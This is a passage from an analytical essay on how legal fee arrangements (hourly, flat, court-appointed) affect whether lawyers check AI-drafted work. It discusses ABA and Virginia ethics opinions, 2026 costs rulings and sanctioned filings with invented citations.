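The Maryland case is a poor comparison, though, because a lawyer who does almost nothing leaves the client without the service, while one who works quickly with AI may deliver all of it. Josten (2025), in *Is ABA Formal Opinion 512 off the mark?*, finds the limits on hourly bills understandable but the limits on the alternative to hourly billing potentially troubling. Josten wrote for Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to law firms and so benefits if firms can keep the savings. LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal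 Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* also welcomes much of the opinion but argues it "misfires" on fees.

The critics' strongest argument is about risk. Under a flat fee, the lawyer absorbs the loss when a job takes longer than expected and keeps the gain when it takes less time. If lawyers have to hand back the gains but still absorb the losses, they earn at most what they would have earned by the hour, and sometimes less. They would then have good reason to stay with hourly billing.

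Virginia adopted the critics' view. On 24 November 2025 the Supreme Court of Virginia approved *Legal Ethics Opinion 1901* (2025), which the Virginia State Bar had submitted, with immediate effect. The opinion relies on the wording of the state's rule on fees, which treats the time a job takes and the skill it demands as parts of the same factor. AI can greatly reduce the time, but the court reasoned that it may also increase the skill required, because lawyers need specialised knowledge to prompt the system and to verify, supplement and integrate its output. The court considers the expertise needed to evaluate AI content critically a valuable service that a fee may reflect.

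The court also considered the results obtained, another factor in the rule. It concluded that charging the same non-hourly fee with AI as without it is not unreasonable in itself. The court thought market rates might fall over time, but saw no reason for an ethics rule to make lawyers give up all the benefit of using AI while clients still receive value.

The ABA committee wrote that an unchanged flat fee "may be" unreasonable, and the Virginia court wrote that it isn't automatically unreasonable. Both statements can be true, but the two opinions differ over how much weight to give the time saved. The Virginia court doesn't want it to be the deciding factor.

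Virginia's reasoning has a more important gap when it comes to checking. A fee that rewards the ability to evaluate AI output pays the same whether or not the lawyer uses that ability on a particular draft. Virginia requires lawyers to explain their fees adequately, and the court noted that a client may need more explanation when AI has greatly reduced the time. A lawyer who justifies the price by pointing to careful evaluation at least gives the client something to ask about. But the rule only requires the lawyer to explain the fee, so a client can be told that the lawyer is good at spotting AI errors without learning whether the lawyer looked for any.

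The Law Society's limits on billing time apply to time-based fees, so they do not address this dispute. The survey in Legal Futures suggests that UK and Irish firms bill most matters in other ways.

### What a smaller flat fee does to checking

The seven-hour task can show how the size of a flat fee matters. Suppose a lawyer used to charge $3,500 for a brief (seven hours at $500). With AI, drafting now takes ten minutes of the lawyer's time and checking takes half an hour. The other figures come from the earlier example: the lawyer's time costs $300 an hour, there is a 5% chance of a serious error, a check catches 80% of errors, and an uncaught error costs the lawyer an average of $2,000 in penalties.

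The fee could stay the same, fall to $333 to cover 40 minutes of drafting and checking at the old rate, or fall to $83 to cover the drafting alone. The table shows the lawyer's profit after expected penalties.

| Flat fee | Profit without the check | Profit with the check |
|---|---|---|
| $3,500 (uncut) | $3,350 | $3,280 |
| $333 (drafting and checking time) | $183 | $113 |
| $83 (drafting time only) | −$67 | −$137 |

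In every row, the lawyer is $70 better off without the check, so a purely self-interested lawyer with a single brief to write will skip it under both the Virginia and ABA rules. A larger fee doesn't change this, because the lawyer gets it with or without the check.

The size of the fee does affect who takes the work. At $83, both a careful lawyer and a careless one who expects the average penalty lose money on every brief. Only lawyers who expect to mostly escape punishment would accept that fee, and for them an unchecked brief is profitable if the average penalty is below about $670. A client who bargains the fee down in line with drafting time may therefore be choosing among the lawyers least likely to check.

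Opinion 512 doesn't require a cut of that size. The committee treats review as billable work under an hourly fee, so it would be odd for it to object to a flat fee that covers review. Pressure for such a cut is more likely to come from clients. Colliander (2026) notes in *Krävde AI-rabatt på advokatnotan*, a Swedish news report, that Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citi have told their law firms that bills should shrink as AI takes over routine work. If the banks measure the saving by drafting time alone, the reduced fee will leave no allowance for checking.

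A larger fee also gives the lawyer more to lose if the client leaves. In the example, skipping the check gains the lawyer $70 but lets an extra error through 4% of the time, so it is worth the risk only if the client's future business is worth less than $1,750. At the uncut fee, one further brief brings in $3,280, which is enough to make the lawyer check even if the client would discover only a little over half of such errors. At $333, it would take at least 16 further briefs to make the lawyer check. Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's finding about price competition rests on the same reasoning.

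It's an expensive way to encourage checking, however. The client pays $3,167 more than under the middle fee for a check worth $400, and still can't see whether the lawyer made it. The garage experiment on repeat business gives little reason to rely on this approach. A low flat fee for the draft with a separate hourly charge for the check would be cheaper. It would restore the reward for checking at a cost of $250, but the client would again risk paying for a check that nobody made.

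### The costs rulings of 2026

The fee rules govern what lawyers charge their own clients. But in many cases the losing side has to pay some of the winner's legal costs, so it has an incentive to argue that AI should have reduced them. Courts in the United States and England dealt with versions of this argument in 2026.

The American case began with an allegation that several people had stolen trade secrets for a Chinese manufacturer. McHugh (2026) recounts in *Flux Drive Inc. v. Rong* that a federal court in Colorado dismissed the claims against an Illinois couple and their partnership because it had no jurisdiction over them. A Colorado statute then required the plaintiffs to pay these defendants' legal fees. The court awarded the full "lodestar", the hours reasonably worked multiplied by a reasonable hourly rate. Colliander puts this award at $114,663. Law360's *10th Circ. Backs Fee Award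 In Trade Secret Fight* gives a total of $183,000, which appears to include the supplemental award for later work.

On appeal, Flux Drive argued, among other things, that the defence lawyers had billed for routine tasks and that their use of AI should have reduced the bill. The defendants replied that their lawyers had checked all the AI-assisted research and that Flux Drive could not point to any inflated entry. On 30 October 2026 the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Colorado, sided with the defendants. It accepted that AI can reduce the hours a case needs, and therefore the fee. But it said that lawyers must verify the cases they cite, and that Flux Drive had offered no evidence that the hours worked were unreasonable.

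Colliander reports that Michael Berman, a lawyer who writes about electronic evidence, connected the ruling with Joshua Yuvaraj's "verification-value paradox". Yuvaraj argues that the time generative AI saves in legal work often goes into checking its output. How often this happens must depend on the task. If AI cuts the time for a draft from seven hours to ten minutes, checking would have to take almost seven hours to use up the saving, but checking one doubtful citation could use up the 20 minutes saved on a short letter.

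Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reports that the same court has since begun requiring human review of every filing that uses AI. According to Colliander, the proposed version would have had lawyers certify that a person had checked every citation, quotation and legal analysis. Such a rule makes it hard for an opponent to dismiss the checking hours as unnecessary, but it does not pay a flat-fee lawyer for them. In the earlier worked example, that lawyer starts to check when the average penalty per uncaught error reaches $3,750. The court had ordered one lawyer to pay only $1,000 in February over invented cases, so the rule would have to raise the expected penalty considerably to make a flat-fee lawyer check.

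In England, Mr Justice Richards, sitting in the Patents Court, considered costs not yet incurred. English courts often approve a budget in advance for each stage of a case. One of the largest stages can be disclosure, in which each side searches its documents and hands over the relevant ones. Lee reports that a party asked the judge to reduce a defendant's disclosure budget because AI should make the work cheaper. The judge refused to cut it on that basis, for reasons similar to those the American court later gave.

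The third ruling is about the cost of the AI itself. In *Foster and Hitchens v Wargrave on Thames Housing Association*, two tenants challenged a possession order without a lawyer and won. They had paid £124 a month for a year, £1,488 in all, for a specialist AI research tool. On 19 November 2026 Mr Justice Sweeting ordered the housing association to reimburse them for the subscription. He reasoned that it was not a payment for legal services but could count as a disbursement, an expense incurred for the case, if it passed the usual test of being reasonable and proportionate (Rose, 2026, *Court allows successful LiPs to recover cost of AI legal research tool*).

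It passed because the tenants had bought the tool specifically for this case, the dispute was mainly about the law, and the tool had made "a real contribution" to arguments that the judge found careful and focused. He also thought it would be odd if lawyers could use their standing AI resources while people representing themselves could not, in effect, use similar tools. He stressed that the cost of such subscriptions would not be automatically recoverable.

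The tenants recovered the full cost of their software subscription, but Lee notes that the judge substantially reduced their claim for their own time. Although the ruling doesn't set a price for checking, people in the tenants' position have to check the work themselves. If courts regularly reimburse software more generously than hours, these people will recover the cost of producing a draft more easily than the cost of checking it.

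Law firms face a different test when they charge for software. ABA Opinion 512 treats a tool that a firm uses across its practice as overhead, like a spell-checker, so the firm may not bill for it separately unless the client has agreed. The firm can normally pass on a per-use charge for running AI over one client's documents as an expense. The Law Society asks solicitors to explain any separate AI charge clearly and agree it in advance.

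### Proving that AI should have cut the hours

Flux Drive argued that the use of AI in itself meant the bill should be lower. To succeed, a party would need to show how long the work should have taken with the tool, including the checking, and identify the billing entries that exceeded that time.

Suppose a time sheet lists seven hours for researching and drafting a brief, and the AI tool's usage log records that it produced the draft in ten minutes. If the brief cites a dozen cases and each takes ten minutes to read and compare with the argument, checking them takes two hours. The party could then ask the lawyers to explain the remaining four hours and fifty minutes. They might have a good explanation, such as having thrown out the AI's first argument or rewritten most of the draft, but they would have to give it. A general complaint about AI would not require them to explain any specific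 hours.

The lawyers who sent the bill also hold the usage log, and they can often keep their prompts and drafts confidential. An opponent could look for indirect evidence instead, such as what the same firm billed for similar briefs before it adopted AI, how long the opponent's own lawyers spent on the same motion, or what the firm tells prospective clients about the time its tools save.

There was more persuasive evidence in a case unrelated to AI, in which the Ninth Circuit (2026), another federal appeals court, upheld the halving of a fee award from $9,661.11 to $4,830.55. Much of the brief was an irrelevant account of medical evidence that the court had prohibited. The lawyer had also represented the same client in an earlier appeal and could paste in large parts of the previous brief, so 30.7 hours was unreasonable. The lower court could see the copying by comparing the two briefs.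 It couldn't have detected AI drafting that way, because to a judge, much as to a client, a brief drafted in ten minutes may look exactly like one that took seven hours.

Evidence should be easier to find for a disclosure budget, since companies sell document review at a price per document. Robinson (2026), in *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey*, reports that 18 of the 23 respondents who priced both kinds of review put generative AI in a lower price band than on-site review by lawyers. The survey had only 47 responses, and general price bands wouldn't settle the budget for a particular case. A party would do better with a quotation for the actual documents, plus the cost of having lawyers reread a sample to test the AI's decisions. If the party leaves out the cost of that check, the other side can reply that the budget is incomplete.

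A losing party in England also has some help that Flux Drive lacked. When a court assesses costs on the usual "standard basis", it resolves any doubt about whether they were reasonable in favour of the paying party. A challenger who raises a real doubt about an entry may therefore succeed without proving exactly how long the task should have taken.

This gives law firms reasons both to keep detailed records and to avoid keeping them. A log of which cases a lawyer opened, and for how long, is the best way to justify charging for the hours spent checking. But the same log may show that the draft took ten minutes, and a firm that billed for much more time than drafting and checking took would be safer without it.

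## Hourly fees: law firms that filed unchecked AI citations

Of the fee arrangements compared so far, hourly billing gives a lawyer the strongest reason to check an AI draft. Yet firms that usually bill by the hour have filed briefs citing cases that don't exist. Some of the lawyers had to explain in writing who had drafted what and who they thought had checked it. These explanations help show how lawyers decide whether to check a draft, which clients normally can't see.

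### Three filings

Lawyers from two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented Jacquelyn Lacey in her lawsuit against the insurer State Farm. In April 2025 a special master, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle disputes over evidence, asked for a short brief on whether State Farm could withhold certain documents. The special master's later order and the lawyers' sworn accounts are on file with the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025).

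Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was preparing for a trial set to start on 14 April, the day the brief was due. He used three AI tools, two of them built for lawyers, to help make an outline, which he emailed to K&L Gates without mentioning the AI. Keian Vahedy, an associate there, wrote the brief. He checked the cases he had found himself but not the ones in the outline, because he believed somebody had already checked those. Ryan Keech, a K&L Gates partner, gave general comments and presumed that Copeland's firm would check the citations before filing, while Copeland assumed somebody had already checked them.

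About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases didn't exist. The special master emailed the lawyers to say he couldn't confirm two of the citations. They sent a corrected brief the same day, but it still contained about half a dozen AI errors. He threw out the briefs, refused the orders Lacey had sought about the documents, and made the two firms pay $31,100, mostly to cover his fees. He penalised no individual lawyer. At ten minutes each, checking all 27 citations would have taken four and a half hours, or $2,250 at $500 an hour.

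In 2026, State Farm's lawyers cited invented cases in a lawsuit by a California homeowner whose house had burned. According to CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit*, Jacquelene Robinson had prepared some of the filings with an AI tool called Irys. She later confirmed seven citations to non-existent cases across eight filings, as well as wrong case names and quotations. She had thought Irys was tied to her firm's subscription to Westlaw, a legal research database, and that it "performed an internal cite check". Kenneth Katel, the lead trial lawyer, wrote that he hadn't known about the AI but accepted full responsibility. CalMatters reports apologies and a change of firm policy, but no fine.

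Irys does offer a citation check. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* reports that the current documentation describes the check as a separate function, and that the company markets Irys as an alternative to Westlaw. This doesn't establish which features Robinson had, but the check she thought she was getting may have been available as a separate step.

The third firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, is among the most prestigious on Wall Street. *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that on 18 April 2026 the firm apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for invented and misquoted authorities in an emergency motion. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency 'Please Don't Sanction Us'* quotes the apology letter at length. The firm had two compulsory training modules on AI and a manual telling lawyers to "trust nothing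 and verify everything". Whoever prepared the motion hadn't followed the AI policy, and the firm's ordinary citation review missed the errors.

The firm sent the judge roughly 40 corrections, many of them minor. Above the Law doesn't identify the drafter or the reviewer, and describes the harm to the clients as a couple of weeks' delay. The firm also had to reread everything else it had filed in the matter, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026).

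### Were they billing by the hour?

Clients probably paid by the hour in two of the three cases. Neither the order in Lacey's case nor these press reports say how the clients were paying, so this is a guess based on what is usual. Thomson Reuters' *The 2000 hour problem* says that 90% of legal spending goes through hourly arrangements. Flat fees made up only 6.7% of invoices at civil litigation firms in the first half of 2026, according to *Reports of the Billable Hour's Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated, 8am Data Finds* (Ambrogi, 2026). Sullivan & Cromwell therefore probably billed by the hour. State Farm's defence lawyers probably did too, since insurers such as The Hartford issue detailed rules about which hours their lawyers may bill.

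It is much less certain that Lacey's lawyers were paid by the hour. People who sue their insurers often pay their lawyers a share of what they win, and neither percentage rules out that arrangement here. Her case is better evidence of how a team loses track of a check than of how hourly pay affects checking.

### Why nobody made the check

The citations may have gone unchecked because the client wouldn't have paid for the work. Some clients refuse to pay for basic research, and a lot of recorded time is never billed. Ambrogi reports data from 8am, a company that provides billing and payment software to more than 60,000 firms, most of them American. At those with 11 or more employees, only 49% of recorded hours ended up on an invoice.

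If that percentage applied to checks, the lawyer in the worked example would collect about $123 on average for a half-hour check instead of $250. With the $80 in avoided penalties, the check would still bring in more than its $150 cost. Checking would lose money only if the share billed fell below 28%, which could well happen if clients single out checking when they cut a bill.

A client could remove this obstacle by agreeing to pay, but there is little sign in the three cases that a client had refused. State Farm's spokesperson said that the company expects its outside lawyers to confirm the accuracy of all their filings, without saying whether it pays for the time. A client's refusal to pay is not among the explanations in the order or the press reports, although a lawyer who hoped to keep the client would be unlikely to mention it.

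A busy lawyer may also skip the check to do other paid work. If that work would bring in $250 for the same half hour, the check is worth doing only if the client pays at least $170 for it, or 68% of the full charge. So a busy lawyer who is paid in full for the check still has reason to do it, but will stop checking after a much smaller write-off than a lawyer with time to spare.

Some evidence suggests that these lawyers were overloaded. Copeland had his trial, and Sullivan & Cromwell's motion was an emergency. In an Alabama bankruptcy case, a lawyer at Gordon Rees, another large firm, told the judge that personal and financial turmoil had made it hard to keep up with her cases. Her firm paid more than $55,000 in legal fees over the invented citations, according to ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm won't be sanctioned for hallucinated cases after paying attorney fees*.

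A higher fee couldn't move a deadline, but it could pay for another person's time. I doubt that would have kept unchecked citations out of Lacey's brief. Copeland was short of time, but the team doesn't seem to have been. Vahedy had offered to help finalise the brief the day before filing, and an Ellis George associate was also working on it.

The fee also may not reach the person who decides whether to check. Perlin points out that associates and many other lawyers receive a fixed salary, sometimes with a bonus for reaching a target number of hours. The $250 billed for checking goes to the firm, so an associate who has already met the target, or has no target, earns nothing extra for staying late to do it.

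### Everyone thought somebody else had checked

The best-supported explanation for Lacey's brief is that no one was clearly responsible for checking all the citations. Vahedy's account is especially useful because he checked some citations and not others in the same brief, for the same client and under the same fee. He trusted the ones he didn't check because they came from Ellis George, where he had previously worked and which he thought highly of.

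His decision not to check would have been reasonable if a colleague had already done so, which he could have found out with one email. In the worked example, a second check by another lawyer is worth making only if there is at least a 22% chance that nobody has made the first. If two lawyers are each 80% sure that the other has checked, both will therefore skip it.

Hourly fees pay both lawyers to check, even if they duplicate each other's work, so they ought to prevent this. But Copeland, Keech and Vahedy each went through all the citations only afterwards, to answer the special master. A fee could help here only if the client paid for a named person to check the citations, so that a missing name on the bill would show that nobody had. K&L Gates had also blocked its lawyers from using legal AI tools without training, but the block didn't cover AI research emailed from another firm.

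Courts don't divide the blame consistently. After a brief in a Kansas patent case included citations invented by ChatGPT, the court fined the lawyer who took responsibility for the brief $5,000 and two lawyers at another firm $3,000 each, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026). Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which the judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute. If courts regularly accept that excuse, the last lawyer to handle a filing has less reason to ask for it earlier.

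### Trusting the tool

Robinson, by contrast, explained that she thought the software had done the check. A purely self-interested lawyer on an hourly fee would have checked again anyway, or at least billed for it, since the profit doesn't depend on finding errors. If Robinson was billing by the hour, her mistake cost her firm some fees. This suggests that she checks when she thinks it necessary, which makes overtreatment less of a concern but leaves the client exposed whenever she misjudges the tool.

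Something similar may have happened at Buchalter, another law firm, where an associate used AI for "wordsmithing". ABA Journal's *Buchalter escapes sanctions after associate who used AI for 'wordsmithing' takes blame* reports that the invented cases appeared in a filing about legal fees. No one caught the errors before the document was filed, even though payment for lawyers' own work was at stake. Perhaps polishing the prose didn't seem like a task that could add a case.

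A fee arrangement can't correct a false belief about what a tool does. Training might, but Sullivan & Cromwell already had extensive training. The firm's letter also shows that a citation review can take place and still fail, so paying for review hours doesn't guarantee a good review.

All these explanations come from lawyers who had been caught, and thinking the work had been checked is easier to forgive than not bothering to check it. The special master had no reason to doubt the sworn statements of Lacey's lawyers, but other lawyers may have had worse reasons for not checking. The cases also can't show that hourly firms check less than others, because nobody knows how many of their filings were checked properly.

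### Are lawyers billing too many hours instead?

The opposite worry is that lawyers use AI to finish quickly and then bill for checking that was unnecessary or never done. Choi's complaint that billable hours discourage efficiency is a prediction based on the incentive, not a measurement. Direct evidence of padded bills for AI review is hard to find. The Austrian computer-repair experiment, in which most of the fraud was billing for time not worked, is a better guide to the risk than anything measured in law firms.

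What does exist is data on total hours, and these haven't fallen.

| Firms | Period | What happened to hours |
|---|---|---|
| 184 US firms, mostly large (Thomson Reuters) | 2025 | Billable hours worked rose 2.5% |
| Firms with 11 or more employees (8am) | First half of 2026, against a year earlier | Hours billed rose nearly 12%; hours recorded fell slightly |
| Solo lawyers (8am) | First half of 2026, against a year earlier | Hours recorded rose nearly 9%; share billed fell from 70% to 69% |
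| Users of Clio's software | 2026 projection, against 2025 | Billable share of the day rises from 39% to 42% |

The first row comes from LawSites' *Legal Tech Spending Surges 9.7% as Firms Race to Integrate AI* (2026) and, for the sample, from Thomson Reuters' *2026 State of the US Legal Market* (2026). Hours rose in the same year that technology spending did. This is surprising given the experiments that Perlin reviews, in one of which AI tools more than doubled lawyers' productivity in some cases. Lawyers may be taking on more work, doing each job more thoroughly, checking more, or padding their hours. Perlin argues that faster tasks needn't mean fewer hours overall, and so far he seems to be right.

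The increase at 8am's larger firms does not look like padding, because a lawyer who pads a bill has to record the extra time, and these firms recorded slightly less time. They billed more because they invoiced 49% of their recorded hours instead of 44%. Clients may be paying for work that firms used to write off, including checks, or the firms may have become better at sending bills. The solo lawyers recorded more time, which fits padding better, but the same would have happened if they had found more clients.

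Clio's *2026 Legal Trends Report* (2026) has the longest data series. Clio, which sells practice-management software, combines anonymised records from tens of thousands of firms that use it with surveys of lawyers and the public. The average lawyer recorded 28% of an eight-hour day as billable in 2016 and 39% in 2025, with 42% projected for 2026. Most of the rise therefore can't be due to the latest AI tools, and some of it happened before lawyers had generative AI.

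The projected gain for 2026 is about 14 minutes a day. One unnecessary half-hour check every other day would be enough to produce it. Replacing 14 minutes of daily administration with client work would also produce it, because the measure is the share of the working day spent on client work. The gain could therefore come from a firm serving more people or overcharging its existing clients.

Clio also reports that firms using its AI take in 8.1% more revenue per responsible lawyer than comparable firms that don't, or roughly $1,800 a month. The firms that chose to buy the software may already have been earning more because they were better run, and Clio has an interest in the comparison because it sells the software. Even if AI caused the whole difference, the extra revenue could come from more clients, higher prices or longer bills. Law360 Pulse's *Firm Revenue Climbs 12.4% In First Half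 Of 2026* (2026) attributes the revenue growth to record increases in billing rates, along with strong demand and higher productivity.

### Clients want the savings

*Law firms must share AI savings with clients, warn GCs* (Legal Futures, 2026) reports that three senior in-house lawyers pressed firms on price at a London event in November. James Kachel of the catering company Compass said the company's legal spending on acquisitions hadn't fallen enough, despite its law firms' investment in AI. Fiona Day of Lloyds Banking Group said the bank now asks firms whether they use AI and what it saves. She also questioned paying £500 an hour for junior lawyers to do work that AI could do for a fraction of the cost.

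This kind of pressure is the most obvious restraint on padded bills, and much of it seems fair. Pia Sarma of News UK didn't want to pay for somebody to sit in a meeting and then spend hours typing up notes, and cutting that work doesn't make briefs less reliable. But junior lawyers also tend to do the work of looking up citations. If a client strikes their hours from the bill without asking what they were for, the firm has to absorb the cost of checking, give the job to someone more expensive, or drop it. A client who asks what AI saved should also ask who checked the output and how long the checking took.

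Perlin describes clients who agree to a flat fee, ask for time records anyway, and then insist on paying whichever amount is lower. Law firms understandably dislike this arrangement, but it might work better than a plain discount. For a quick AI draft, it works like an hourly fee with a cap, so firms are again paid for time spent checking and tempted to record checks that nobody made.

### Telling useful checks from wasteful ones

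A firm can't tell from its total hours whether its lawyers check too much. It would have to record checking separately from drafting and count the serious errors that checking finds. In the worked example, 1,000 half-hour checks cost clients $250,000 and each serious error caught saves them $10,000, so the checks must catch 25 to break even. If 5% of drafts contain a serious error, the checks should catch about 40. If only 0.5% do, they will catch about four, which saves clients $40,000.

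Catching only four errors could also mean that the drafts were as bad as ever and the lawyers made only a tenth of the checks they billed for. A second lawyer could distinguish the two explanations by rechecking a sample. Among 200 drafts, the second lawyer would expect to find about seven serious errors if most of the checks were never made, and probably none if the drafts were good to begin with. Finding about seven would be grounds for a refund, while finding none would be a reason to make fewer checks.

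A check can also miss errors if it covers only the citations. Rafael Patron, an Italian AI specialist writing in Legal Futures' *AI in law firms* (2026), gives the example of a research note with six authorities, all real and correctly cited. The supervising partner confirms the citations, finds the conclusion convincing and signs off the note without testing its reasoning. The note could still apply the wrong legal test or miss the point that would have changed the advice. A firm that counts only invented cases would record the draft as clean, and might conclude that checking was no longer necessary even though the remaining errors had become harder to see.

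Patron suggests sorting work by what an error would cost, because supervisors who try to re-examine everything will fail. Above the Law instead recommends that a junior lawyer print out the cases and check them, and that a more senior lawyer then repeat the check. In the example, the second check costs $250 and prevents an error in 0.8% of drafts, so it is worth buying only when an error would cost the client more than about $31,000. Sullivan & Cromwell's motion was part of an effort to trace billions of dollars, so it easily meets that threshold. A covering letter doesn't, and a bill that shows two lawyers checking one line by line is fairly good evidence of overtreatment.

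## Flat fees: court-appointed defence lawyers

In the worked example, a purely self-interested lawyer on a flat fee skips the check. Criminal courts in the United States offer some of the best evidence on how much real lawyers cut back when extra work is unpaid. These courts have to provide a lawyer for defendants who can't afford one. In most counties, the court appoints a private lawyer or hires one on contract, rather than using a salaried public defender, according to *The Problematic Structure of Indigent Defense Delivery* in the *Michigan Law Review*. These private lawyers are most commonly paid a flat fee, according to *Flat Fee Compensation, Lawyer Incentives, and Case Outcomes in Indigent Criminal Defense* by the economist Andrew Lee (2021).

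Comparing flat-fee and hourly lawyers in the private market would mean little, because lawyers and clients choose each other. For example, a defendant who can afford an expensive lawyer may also have a stronger case. Many courts appoint lawyers by rotation, assigning each defendant the next lawyer on a list. The lawyer usually can't refuse, so hard cases aren't concentrated among particular lawyers. Defendants also can't choose their lawyer or negotiate the fee. In North Carolina, though, a convicted defendant has to repay the lawyer's fee as part of the sentence, while one whose charges are all dismissed pays nothing.

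The most recent cases in these studies date from 2019, before lawyers had generative AI. The findings are about effort in general, so applying them to checking AI-generated work requires some further argument.

### Murder cases in Philadelphia

Since April 1993, the Defender Association, a nonprofit of salaried public defenders, has represented every fifth murder defendant in Philadelphia who can't afford a lawyer. Judges appoint private lawyers for the other four. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) uses this rule to compare the two groups among 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005.

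Many defendants later changed lawyers, because of conflicts of interest or because their families found the money to hire someone. At a later hearing, the formal arraignment, 59.2% of those first assigned a public defender still had one, and 15.5% of those first assigned a private lawyer had switched to one, a difference of 43.7 percentage points. Anderson and Heaton therefore compared defendants by their original assignment, then divided the difference in sentences by the difference in representation. Life sentences went to 26.2% of those first assigned a private lawyer and 19.5% of those first assigned a public defender, a gap of 6.7 points. Having a public defender therefore cut the chance of a life sentence by about 15 points (6.7 divided by 0.437).

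Adjusted for charges and criminal records, the estimated reduction was 16 percentage points, or 62%. Public defenders also reduced murder convictions by 19% and expected time in prison by 24%.

The private lawyers received $1,333 for preparation if the case ended before trial and $2,000 if it went to trial. After the first half-day in court, they earned up to $400 for each additional day. Five full days of trial paid as much as all the preparation, however long it took. Judges and lawyers told Anderson and Heaton that appointed lawyers prepared relatively little and were more likely to go to trial. Public defenders' clients were 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty, which is often a sensible choice for someone who might otherwise face life in prison.

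These incentives resemble those for checking AI-generated work. The lawyers earned nothing for extra preparation, which happened out of sight, but they were paid for time in court, where their work was visible. A firm that charges a flat fee for documents and an hourly fee for hearings gives its lawyers a similar reason to rush the documents.

But the fee can't explain the whole gap, because the two groups differed in many other ways. The public defenders worked in pairs, with investigators and their own budget for expert witnesses. Judges chose the private lawyers, and some interviewees thought judges preferred those who resolved cases quickly. Private lawyers could take on as many cases as they liked. The flat fee was also extremely low. Anderson and Heaton calculate that two appointed lawyers who worked the hours typical of a federal death-penalty trial would have earned just over $2 an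 hour each.

Appointed lawyers' clients also get longer sentences than public defenders' clients in federal courts, which pay appointed lawyers by the hour. Anderson and Heaton cite a study by Radha Iyengar in which federal public defenders obtained sentences 16% shorter than appointed lawyers did, compared with 31% in Philadelphia. The federal cases were far less serious, so the 15-point difference can't simply be attributed to Philadelphia's flat fee.

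### The same lawyers with two kinds of client

*Is Your Lawyer a Lemon?* (Agan, Freedman and Owens, 2017) accounts for differences between lawyers by comparing the results each lawyer gets for appointed clients and for clients who hire the lawyer directly. It uses cases from Bexar County, Texas, where private lawyers take both kinds of client. Defendants with appointed lawyers were 50% more likely to be convicted. Differences between the cases explained about half of the gaps in outcomes, and the tendency of weaker lawyers to join the appointment list explained at most 37%. Much of the remainder came from the same lawyer getting worse results for appointed clients in the same year.

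Lawyers closed their appointed cases 13% faster than their private ones. In a 2010 survey, they also reported spending fewer hours, filing fewer motions and attending fewer hearings on appointed cases.

The pay helps explain why. One San Antonio firm charged a flat $1,000 to $4,000 to defend a first offender accused of possessing a small amount of marijuana. An appointed lawyer could claim $500 for a guilty plea in the same case, which covers two and a half hours at $200 an hour, a typical rate for private criminal work at the time. Until 2009, if the client didn't plead guilty, the lawyer had to claim $75 an hour instead, and a judge could reduce the claim.

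Private clients often pay a flat fee too, so comparing them with court-appointed clients doesn't really test flat fees against hourly ones. Clients with appointed lawyers also bring in less money and have no say in who represents them. They may be harder to defend in ways that court records don't show, although Agan and colleagues' tests suggest that this matters little.

Before July 2009, lawyers could choose a quick flat fee for a guilty plea, but had to submit their hours to a judge if they got the charges dropped. The county then began to offer a flat fee for dismissals too, which removed part of lawyers' financial incentive to favour guilty pleas. Outcomes for defendants improved slightly. Agan and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, but it is consistent with the change in incentives.

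### Two states that switched

Evidence from North Carolina comes closest to isolating the effect of the fee. In June 2017, a pilot programme ordered by the state legislature replaced hourly pay for appointed lawyers with a flat fee per case in six counties. Lee compared changes in those counties with changes in 74 that kept hourly pay, using about 165,000 cases from the state's lower criminal court.

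The flat fee for most misdemeanours was $185. At the old rate of $55 an hour, that pays for 3.36 hours, and lawyers in the six counties had been averaging 3.30. The typical case therefore paid about the same as before, but lawyers no longer earned anything for working an extra hour.

| Measure | Average before the switch | Change under flat fees |
|---|---|---|
| Hours reported per case | 3.7 | Down 11% |
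| Days to close a case | 106 | Down about 25% |
| Cases closed the day lawyer and client first met | 12.0% | Up 4.3 points |
| Guilty pleas | 40.1% | Up 4.7 points |
| Convictions | 44.6% | Up 4.7 points |
| Defendants jailed | 12.6% | Up 4.6 points |

The jailing rate rose by more than a third, which is a large increase for about 25 fewer minutes of work per case. But the true fall in hours may have been larger. Under hourly pay, judges sometimes cut lawyers' claims, and 46% of lawyers in a state survey said they regularly reported fewer hours than they had worked. If they stopped underreporting once their pay no longer depended on their hours, actual work fell by more than the reported 11%.

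Lee found no significant change in the number or mix of cases, or in the experience of the lawyers taking them, and his main results compare the same lawyers before and after. But lawyers with steady private work became about 9 percentage points more likely to stop taking appointed cases. A change in caseloads is harder to rule out. Lee estimates a 17% increase per lawyer, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true change could be zero. If caseloads did rise, that would be another effect of the fee, since lawyers paid per case earn more by taking more cases.

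Six counties is a small number, so Lee repeated the analysis on 1,000 random groups of six counties to see how often chance alone would produce such results. Less than 1% of the groups showed an effect on jailing as large as the original, and about 7% showed an effect on convictions as large as the original. The evidence for an effect on jailing is therefore stronger.

A simple model in Lee's paper describes the choice the lawyers faced. Let *e* be the lawyer's effort and *θ* the weight, between 0 and 1, that the lawyer puts on the client's outcome rather than on income. The hourly rate is *w*, and a little more effort adds *H′* hours to the bill, improves the client's outcome by *X′* and costs the lawyer *γe*. The lawyer works up to the point where:

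- under an hourly fee, (1 − *θ*) × *w* × *H′* + *θ* × *X′* = *γe*;
- under a flat fee, *θ* × *X′* = *γe*.

Under a flat fee, lawyers earn nothing extra for checking, which leaves their concern for the client as the reason to do it. In the earlier worked example, a flat-fee lawyer gains $70 by skipping a check worth $400 to the client. A lawyer willing to give up 17.5 cents to save the client a dollar would make the check anyway. The North Carolina lawyers kept up most of their effort after the switch to flat fees, so many of them evidently had some concern of this kind, or at least strong habits.

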